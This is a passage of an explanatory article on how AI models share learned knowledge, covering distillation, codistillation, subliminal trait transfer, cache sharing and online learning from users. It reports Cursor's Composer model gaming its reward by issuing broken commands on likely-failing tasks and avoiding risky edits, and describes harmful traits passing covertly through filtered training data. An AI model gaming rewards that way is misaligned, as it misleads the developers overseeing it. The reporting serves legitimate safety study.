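The predictions didn't have to be recent. Predictions from a version of the other network that was 50 steps old did little or no harm, and delays of 100 or 250 steps slightly slowed learning. Anil and colleagues explain that every change in the weights changes the gradients, but late in training it changes only a few of the predictions substantially. They add that a given output means the same thing in both networks, whereas a given weight may not.

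Each group occasionally saved its weights to a shared file, and the other group loaded them and ran the network to get the predictions it needed, instead of receiving the predictions directly. A network of this design has about 44 million weights, so the file would take about 700 million bits at 16 bits per weight. In 50 steps, each group processed about 26 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 24,006, the full logits for those tokens would have taken about 10 trillion bits, roughly 14,000 times as much. Sending weights was by far the most compact way to share that many predictions, even though the receiving network couldn't have averaged those weights with its own.

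Running the second network takes extra computation. The processors in this experiment had enough spare capacity for it, but Anil and colleagues estimate that it could add nearly 50% to the computation in the worst case.

The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, where codistillation reached 75% accuracy in 5,250 steps instead of 7,250. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) calls the method promising but says the earlier work showed it was effective in specific scenarios. In the language experiment, for example, there was so much text that training ended before completing one pass through it.

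Today's developers would also reach the limit of gradient averaging at a much larger batch size. The 128 processors shared batches of about half a million tokens, while Merrill and colleagues found that a billion-weight transformer could use batches of about 17 million. Codistillation beat gradient averaging where gradient averaging had stopped improving, so a developer who can still speed up training by adding copies has less reason to use codistillation.

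### Learning from written reasoning

Much recent interest in distillation concerns text, especially the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering. On a hard problem, the chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens and the answer to only a few, so a student trained on both receives far more text than one trained on the answer alone.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much a student gains from the teacher's reasoning. The company trained versions of one pretrained student on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version received the teacher's exact reasoning. The other received the final answers, records of tool use and summaries of the reasoning that an ordinary user would get.

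After this training, the student given the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Both students then had reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student given the exact reasoning was then ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and behind with less. The reinforcement learning seems to have made up for much of what the summaries left out.

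A teacher can also score the student's work instead of supplying its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. If the answer is 5,000 tokens long and each probability takes 16 bits, the student receives 80,000 bits. In reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward, it would receive at most one bit. The probabilities also show where the answer went wrong, so on-policy distillation should need many fewer attempts when a good teacher is available. But reinforcement learning can reward a solution the teacher would never have produced.

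A student can sometimes improve a great deal after training on very little text. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand worked solutions to mathematics problems, each 5,000 tokens long. At 3.3 bits a token, the solutions contain about 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. If the model's scores then rose sharply, the solutions might mainly have taught it to write out its steps and check them, rather than new mathematics, since it would already have processed trillions of tokens, including a lot of mathematics.

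In the digit experiment, changing a single bias removed 119 of the student's 133 errors on 3s. The change carried almost no information about the shape of a 3, but it let the student use what it had already learned. One could distinguish the two kinds of gain by giving the same thousand solutions to a model with much less earlier training. If that model improved far less, most of the first model's ability was there before it saw the solutions.

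### Copying through public interfaces

In 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a very large scale by collecting text from the developers' public services. OpenAI calls this adversarial distillation and defines it in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* as the systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or reproduce another.

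Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed counts in February. The company said that three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The company's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The counts had grown enormously. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) carries the figure for Alibaba, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) has the others:

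| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI traced one campaign to a network of over 15,000 users, with a peak of 16,000 requests on two days in July. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models (TechInformed, 2026).

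These numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for limiting advanced chip exports to China. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged campaigns. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. However, three US agencies support the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges.

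That suggests something like a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain about 151 billion tokens. At 3.3 bits each, this is about 500 billion bits, half of the trillion that Hinton attributes to one exchange between copies of a large network. The exchanges took place over three months, so the average rate was about 63,000 bits a second, roughly the capacity of one digital telephone line. Nearly 5,000 people talking without stopping would convey information at the same rate. Machines can transfer this much through text, even though each token carries only a few bits, because they can write and read a great many tokens at once.

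The estimate is probably too high as a measure of new information, since many of the answers would have resembled one another or repeated things the student already knew. Some of the exchanges may never have been used for training. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the students improved. The agencies say that distillation lets these companies develop models much faster and at lower cost, and Anthropic says much the same, but neither compares a model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them.

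A student that learns from text can change teachers quickly, whatever the new teacher's design. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Speed in data, computation and quality

Whether distillation is "far slower" than sharing weights depends on what one measures, because distillation can require relatively little data. Hinton and colleagues say that a small model can often train on much less data than its teacher needed, because each list of probabilities contains more information than a label. The 151 billion tokens in the estimate for Alibaba are only 1.5% of a ten-trillion-token training run. Sharing weights, where possible, still requires less data than distillation, since a copy that loads a finished set of weights needs no examples.

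The difference in computation is greater. Loading two terabytes of weights over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes less than three minutes, and the new copy is then ready to use. A student model has to process every token of its training data and adjust its weights along the way, which for a large model may take days on thousands of processors.

Whether distillation saves money also depends on the cost of the teacher. Suppose that training a teacher costs $100 million, distilling it into a smaller student costs $5 million, and training an equally good student without distillation costs $20 million. A developer who already has the teacher saves $15 million per student, but one who has to train the teacher first saves money overall only after distilling seven students.

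Training the teacher and student together, called codistillation, can reduce the number of training steps. Anil and colleagues trained two networks for 18,000 steps and then distilled them into a third, which took another 9,000. With codistillation, two networks reached roughly the same error after 10,000 steps. Summed over all the networks, that is 20,000 steps instead of 45,000.

Distillation worked well in all these experiments, with students keeping 86% to 91% of the available improvement. It is far more dependable than plain averaging when networks have different starting weights. But a student learns only what it can infer from the teacher's outputs on the examples it is given. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test digits wrong. Adjusting its biases reduced this to 13.2%. A copy of the teacher's weights would have got 0.67% wrong, without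 needing any examples.

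## Hidden transfer between a teacher and student with the same start

A student network that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up traits from the teacher's outputs that a human reader would not find there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. It falls between distillation and averaging because the student receives only the teacher's outputs, as in distillation, but must share the teacher's starting weights, as in averaging.

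### A love of cats in lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenter gives a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) with the statement that the model loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything else. The experimenter fine-tunes the original model, without the prompt, on the remaining lists and then asks for its favourite animal.

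Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The original model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time and the student 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, answered "cat" 2.9% of the time, so fine-tuning on numbers doesn't by itself create the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so the signal can't just be that the teacher picks certain numbers more often.

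Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. When the teacher had harmful tendencies, its students gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), a press summary in Japanese. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one of these answers.

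The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, and largely failed between different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting weights. A shared start was not always enough. In tests with Qwen, Cloud and colleagues found the effect for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

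### Why a step towards the teacher helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. If the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on some task, and the student then takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs, the student will not get worse at the teacher's task. The student will get slightly better unless the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged.

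In the original café, both networks start with coffee at $1 and buns at $2. The teacher takes one step on the $6 receipt for two coffees, which raises its coffee price to $2.60. The student never gets that receipt, only the teacher's total of $4.60 for one coffee and one bun. The student's own total for that order is $3, and nothing in the order shows which price is too low, so a step of the usual size raises both by 32 cents. Its total for two coffees rises from $2 to $2.64, and its squared error on the teacher's receipt falls from 16 to 11.3.

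A student with a different start can go the wrong way. If its prices are $2 for coffee and $4 for buns, it charges $6 for the same order, which is more than the teacher does. It lowers both prices by 28 cents, and its squared error on the coffee receipt rises from 4 to 6.6. The gap between the first student's bill and the teacher's came entirely from what the teacher had learned, whereas the second student's gap came mostly from its different starting prices. (With enough varied orders, the second student would still arrive at the teacher's prices, but only because two weights are easy to pin down.)

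The general proof works the same way. Let Δ_T be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. After a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. As Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = ε × JᵀJΔ_T

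where ε is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the products gives their inner product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε × |JΔ_T|²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. In the café, the inner product is 1.60 × 0.32 + 0 × 0.32, or about 0.51. The teacher's change was itself a step down the gradient g of its own loss, so Δ_T = −η × g, where η is the teacher's step size. The student's step therefore changes that loss by about

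g · Δ_S = −(ε/η) × |JΔ_T|²

which is zero or negative.

The proof assumes that the teacher and student start out identical and each take one small gradient step. Real training takes thousands of steps, and Zhang and Chen stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. In their experiments with small networks, students did better as the teacher moved further from the start, since there was more to detect, but did worse once it had moved too far for the approximation to hold. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the benefit will be, so it could be too small to notice.

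### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a handwritten-digit classifier that has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits, using only the ten ordinary outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never receives images of digits, labels or any of the teacher's ten digit scores.

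Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. At 16 bits per number, three outputs for each of 60,000 noise pictures total 2.9 million bits, about two thirds the size of the network's weights.

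Kitkana and Arora also compared the student's gradient at each step with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but they were slightly aligned on 78% of the steps. When they removed the aligned part of the student's gradient, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the three extra outputs just as well as before. This small alignment, added up over many steps, therefore seems to account for nearly all of the transfer, which extends the one-step theorem to a full training run, at least for this small network.

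In Li and colleagues' version, students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy, and students with different ones reached 9.52%. When only the weights of the extra outputs could change, accuracy was no better than guessing. All the outputs draw on the same hidden layers, so training the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs pulls those layers towards the teacher's. The digit outputs can then use these layers, even though they were not trained directly. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that the extra outputs work because a shared start gives both networks a common coordinate system, rather than because the outputs contain information about the labels.

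Ordinary outputs may reveal much less. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. A student with the same start learned only from the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. With four hidden units, the student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher did. Wider networks passed on less of the confusion, and two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost none. (A simulated quantum network passed on 95%.)

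### Which numbers carry the preference

The digit experiment doesn't explain why the numbers a language model writes would be related to cats. Zur, Ying and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain tokens are entangled. A language model has far more tokens than independent directions in its last layer, so raising the probability of "owl" can also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

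Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that the transfer persisted when they left the entangled tokens out of the training data. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, the rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. The transfer mostly disappeared when training ignored those positions.

This is strong evidence against entanglement as the whole explanation, but entanglement may still matter in some cases. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave models a favourite number and tested whether the preference passed to a student. None of it passed once the number's output weights had been separated from those of its neighbours. Most of these neighbours were other numbers, though, which are more obviously related to one another than owls are to "087". *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*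 (2026) adds that a "link" between two tokens can mean four different things, from appearing together in the model's outputs to one controlling the other, and that evidence for one kind of link doesn't establish the others.

### A constant push inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more complete explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a system prompt about cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals. They measured this vector by averaging the difference between the model's signals with the cat prompt and its signals with a neutral one.

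To test whether the vector was responsible, they removed it from a teacher that still had its cat prompt, and the teacher's numbers then passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers passed the preference on. The student had learned a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the student's new behaviour. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect remains unexplained.

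The vector makes the model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways that depend on the model's particular weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats but not the shift in the numbers. The student can imitate those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would not be linked to a fondness for cats. Blank and colleagues checked this with two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. Each model's vectors helped it predict its own numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

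The theory also helps predict which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to the model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the signal is simple. Students trained to match only two to five randomly chosen values, out of the 3,584 in the teacher's internal signal, still chose cats 50% to 63% of the time.

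*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) similarly compares the student's training to learning a new system prompt. Adding random tokens or emojis to the student's prompt strengthened the effect, even in Llama-3 models, which had shown little of it before. The added tokens may give the student more room to store such an instruction.

### How easily the effect disappears

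Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small adapter. The effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A preference for cats transferred best with a small adapter, while a preference for eagles transferred best with one eight times larger.

The student's system prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that introduced the model as Qwen, one that introduced it as ChatGPT, or none. These are the percentages of answers that mentioned a wolf, for one size of adapter:

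| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained as ChatGPT almost always mentioned wolves when tested as ChatGPT and almost never when tested as Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to tokens shared by training and testing. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

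These findings fit poorly with the first account. The theorem applies to ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, and Cloud and colleagues reported that in small networks the effect appeared after a single step and did not depend on the choice of optimizer. In language models, Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found that transfer needed an optimizer such as Adam and did not occur with plain gradient descent, even when the student learned the numbers about equally well. Plain gradient descent uses a single step size for all the weights, so a few very large gradients obscured the faint signal. Another group has reported success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it.

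The theorem is still correct, but it guarantees only that the student won't move in the wrong direction. Whether the student moves far enough to matter depends on details the theorem leaves out. Nief and colleagues' explanation also has a gap, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

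### What the student actually learns

Most of these experiments used teachers that liked something, so they couldn't show whether students had learned to prefer cats or just to mention them. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) also trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students had learned to mention cats, but mostly hadn't picked up the teacher's dislike of them.

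The attitude did matter for some traits. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is unclear how more complex ones would pass to a student. Their result with harmful teachers suggests that at least one broader tendency can pass too.

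Hidden transfer is a very inefficient way to share knowledge on purpose. Amjith and colleagues trained each student on 100,000 replies of ten two-digit numbers, which can contain up to 6.6 million bits, while picking one animal out of a thousand takes only ten. The teacher acquired its preference from a prompt of a few sentences, and the same prompt can be given to a copy of the model to make it favour cats.

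The effect matters because it can pass on traits that nobody meant to share. Developers often train a new version of a model on text written by an earlier one. If both come from the same base model, removing every visible sign of a fault from the text may not stop the fault from spreading. Hollinsworth, a researcher at the AI safety organization FAR.AI who was speaking for himself, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies. Ordinary text may pass on traits less strongly than random numbers do, but Li and colleagues found that it still passes them on. When the teacher that favored cats answered medical questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, its students chose cats 34.3% of the time.

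The risk should be much smaller when a company trains its own model on text from a rival's chatbot, since the two models usually have different starting weights. The company's model would learn mainly from the meaning of the text.

A trait that can't be seen in the training text may still be detectable in the student. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words each student's weight changes made more likely, and used those words to identify the hidden trait in nearly every case, without access to the numbers used in training.

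## Whether copies in use pool what they learn

In nearly every case so far, the copies shared what they learned during training. Hinton's best-known illustration seems to cover copies in everyday use as well. He compares digital copies to 10,000 people who share knowledge instantly, so that "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". A listener could reasonably believe that correcting a chatbot's mistake in Lisbon also corrects it in Seoul a moment later.

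In March 2026, a physicist quoted the line in the Korean online newspaper OhmyNews and argued that it could seriously mislead the public about how chatbots work.

### Weights that stay fixed

The physicist's main objection is that chatbots don't learn from conversations. Developers train a model before releasing it, and its weights then stay the same until the next version. A chatbot can seem to learn because software saves earlier messages and adds them to later prompts.

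Suppose a copy of the café network goes into service with coffee priced at $2.60. It will charge $2.60 all day, even if customers complain. If it could read messages, a customer might tell it that coffee costs $3 and get the right bill for the rest of that conversation, but it would charge the next customer $2.60 again.

This objection is correct for ordinary chatbots. But Hinton's fuller descriptions are about training, where his illustration works much better because every copy's gradient affects all the other copies before the next step.

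The physicist also doubts that a popular chatbot could learn while answering so many people. An AI system the physicist consulted estimated that the chatbot would have to answer a new question every few tens of microseconds. No single machine could do that, but companies divide the questions among many thousands of machines. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as just processing it, so learning from every conversation would be very expensive but not impossible. The quality of the conversations is a bigger obstacle because, as the physicist points out, someone would have to filter out jokes, errors and malicious messages.

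Finally, the physicist asks what would happen if one server's experience would lower a weight and another's would raise it. Such conflicts occur in every training batch, and averaging handles them well as long as the copies exchange their changes often. They become a serious problem when copies learn very different things for a long time before averaging, as the merged specialists did.

### Copies that give different answers

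Hinton often says that digital copies do "exactly the same thing". The physicist replies that differences in hardware, software and the handling of random numbers can change the result. Engineers may understand "exactly" to mean "almost exactly", but the public takes the word literally.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using a setting that always picks the most likely token, which should remove all chance. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

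The differences come from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' questions together, and the number of questions affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

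The researchers rewrote the main operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of questions. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar feature to SGLang, a program for running language models.

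This fix doesn't guarantee that different kinds of processor will produce the same results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also change a model's answers significantly. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

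The physicist is therefore right that copies in different data centres don't always do exactly the same thing. This matters little for averaging, which requires only that a weight in a given position plays the same role in every copy. Any machine can load the same weights from a file without changing any bits. If rounding changed copy A's first gradient in the café from −16 to −16.01, the mean would change from −8 to −8.005. Averaging still works for copies trained with DiLoCo, which take hundreds of steps on different text between exchanges and so should move much further apart in their weights than rounding would move them.

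Exact arithmetic is more important in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Because they round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. When Thinking Machines Lab ignored this mismatch, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the researchers either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs' results identical to the last bit.

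### Products that learn from their users

Some products pool experience from everyday use. Google has used federated averaging to train the word predictions in its Gboard phone keyboard, so phrases that many people type can improve the predictions for everyone. Robotics researchers have trained one shared network on the attempts of several robot arms practising at the same time.

The AI code editor Cursor has some of the best-documented examples. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and two colleagues, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, and Cursor uses their decisions as rewards for reinforcement learning.

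In a simplified version of the method, the model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and nothing if it makes no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore scores highest by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

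The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 25. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer distractions, so the model mostly learned when to suggest nothing.

Cursor collects the suggestions and the programmers' responses, trains the model on them centrally and sends the new weights to its servers, so the copies don't calculate changes to their own weights. This is equivalent to averaging gradients computed by each copy, but the messages can be much smaller. A decision to accept or reject a suggestion carries at most one bit. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next step, and the model handles about 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The decisions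 therefore total at most 33 million bits, or about four megabytes, although training also requires the code that surrounded each suggestion.

Cursor has to repeat this process often because the method needs data from the current version of the model. Once the weights change, the old responses relate to suggestions from a model no longer in use.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version on a set of tests before releasing it.

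Cursor's own figures show modest improvements. In a comparison between groups of users, edits by an updated Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. Users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor has since released newer versions, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that Composer 2.5 is based on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. A company that switches to an unrelated base model can still train it on users' reactions, though it can't simply add the old weight changes to it.

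A delay of two to five hours is short compared with the months between most chatbot releases. Cursor's system still differs from Hinton's 10,000 people because one person's discovery hardly affects an update. If each of 30 million requests counts equally, a lesson found in only one has a thirty-millionth of the influence. Jackson and colleagues say that the rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. The system is much better at learning habits that help many users than at learning a fact that only one of them has come across.

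Learning from users can also spread bad habits. When every copy receives the same update, a mistake in the reward can affect all users at once. Cursor's Composer model uses commands to read files and run programs, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

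### Models that change their weights during use

Cursor updates a widely used model several times a day, so other developers keep their models' weights fixed partly by choice. According to Jain and colleagues, most other developers train on fixed datasets or pay people to judge answers, then release a new model every few months. But Cursor has an unusually clear sign of success, because a programmer either keeps an edit or doesn't. Someone who asks a chatbot about medieval history may not know whether the answer was right.

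Researchers are also developing models that could learn continually from what they read. In SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a model that receives new information writes its own training material and can also choose settings for the training. Fine-tuning on this material then makes a lasting change to the weights. Jyothish Pari, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that the aim is a model that can "keep improving itself".

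NVIDIA describes another method, TTT-E2E, in which a model trains on a text as it reads it. The model predicts each next token and adjusts its weights, which come to hold a compressed version of what it has read. The method is meant to handle long texts efficiently, since an ordinary transformer refers back to every earlier token, which takes longer as the text grows.

Neither method by itself lets copies pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each adjusted their weights to a different user's documents, they would become a thousand different models. Averaging them once would dilute each copy's changes and could put one user's private information into a model that everyone uses. So a company might have good reasons to let copies learn during use but keep what they learn separate.

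### Notes that every copy can read

A copy can already share a discovery with all the others within seconds by writing it down. Suppose one copy in the café finds out that a bun now costs $5 and saves "buns now cost $5" to a shared file. Every copy that reads the file can charge the right price on its next order. The note carries about 24 bits at Hinton's rate of six bits a word. Sharing it requires no training or averaging, and the copies don't need to have the same weights.

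This is closer to Hinton's 10,000 people than anything Cursor does, although it relies on language. Developers already use such files. The AI writer Sebastian Raschka discusses files named SKILL.md, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task so that a model doesn't have to work out the procedure every time. But he warns that instructions written for an older model can keep a newer one from finding a better solution.

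Notes also become harder to use as they accumulate. If 10,000 copies each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would produce 10 million words daily. No copy could read all of that before every task, so each would have to search for the relevant notes and might miss some. A copy also has to process a note again each time it needs the information, which it wouldn't have to do if the knowledge were in its weights. Some skills are also hard for both machines and people to put into words.

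### Sharing internal signals

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cache-to-Cache* that language models working together normally exchange text. Text is slow to write because a model has to produce it one token at a time, and it leaves out most of the information in the model's internal signals.

A transformer stores lists of numbers called keys and values for each token it processes, and uses them when processing later tokens. This store is called the KV cache. A small model might store 50,000 numbers per token, or 800,000 bits at 16 bits each, while the token itself carries at most about 17 bits.

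Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly. An engineer can have one copy process a long manual and let the others start from its cache. Like sharing a gradient, this saves computation but adds no information that isn't in the manual.

Models with different weights need a translator. Fu and colleagues trained a network, which they call a fuser, to combine the caches of two models that have read the same question. For each layer n of the receiving model, the new cache is

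new cache = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

where Cₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₙ is the cache from the corresponding layer of the other model, and Fₙ is the part of the fuser for that layer. A gate decides whether each layer uses the addition. The weights of both models stay fixed, and only the fuser learns.

They compared this with a system in which the other model wrote an analysis of each question for the receiver to read. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and three partners, sharing caches raised average accuracy on four tests by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points over sharing text. Sharing caches was also faster. In one comparison, the partner took 1.3 seconds to write its 80-token analysis, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds. The paper gives an average speedup of 2.5 times, which matches the results for two partners. With the third, sharing caches was 14 times faster because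 that partner often ignored its instructions and wrote far too much.

The accuracy results look less impressive in light of another experiment, in which Fu and colleagues paired the receiver with an identical copy of itself. These are the average scores on the four tests, with the similarly sized Qwen2.5-0.5B as the other model:

| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% |
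| Receiver reading the other model's text | 42.6% |
| Receiver sharing caches with an identical copy | 46.4% |
| Receiver sharing caches with the other model | 48.0% |

Pairing the receiver with an identical copy of itself produced 9.4 of the 11 points gained, even though the copy had no knowledge that the receiver lacked. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding and training the fuser, which had 478 million weights, not many fewer than the receiver. What the other model knew and the receiver didn't seems to have contributed only about 1.5 points. The text-sharing system had no comparable training, so the experiment doesn't show that caches are much better than text for sharing knowledge.

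In tests, as the partner got larger, the benefit of sharing caches generally grew faster than the benefit of sharing text. But a poor partner can mislead the receiver with either method. Each fuser also works for only one pair of models in one direction, so connecting ten different models in every direction would take 90 fusers. Fu and colleagues say that reducing this burden is an open problem.

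A shared cache helps with one question or conversation but doesn't change the receiver's weights. To use the cache later, the receiver would have to store a copy or get it again.

### One model editing another's weights

In November 2026, four MIT researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights directly. *Like gene editing for neural networks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the edits raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, according to the Russian report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026). At 16 bits each, the new values take up 2.1 million bits.

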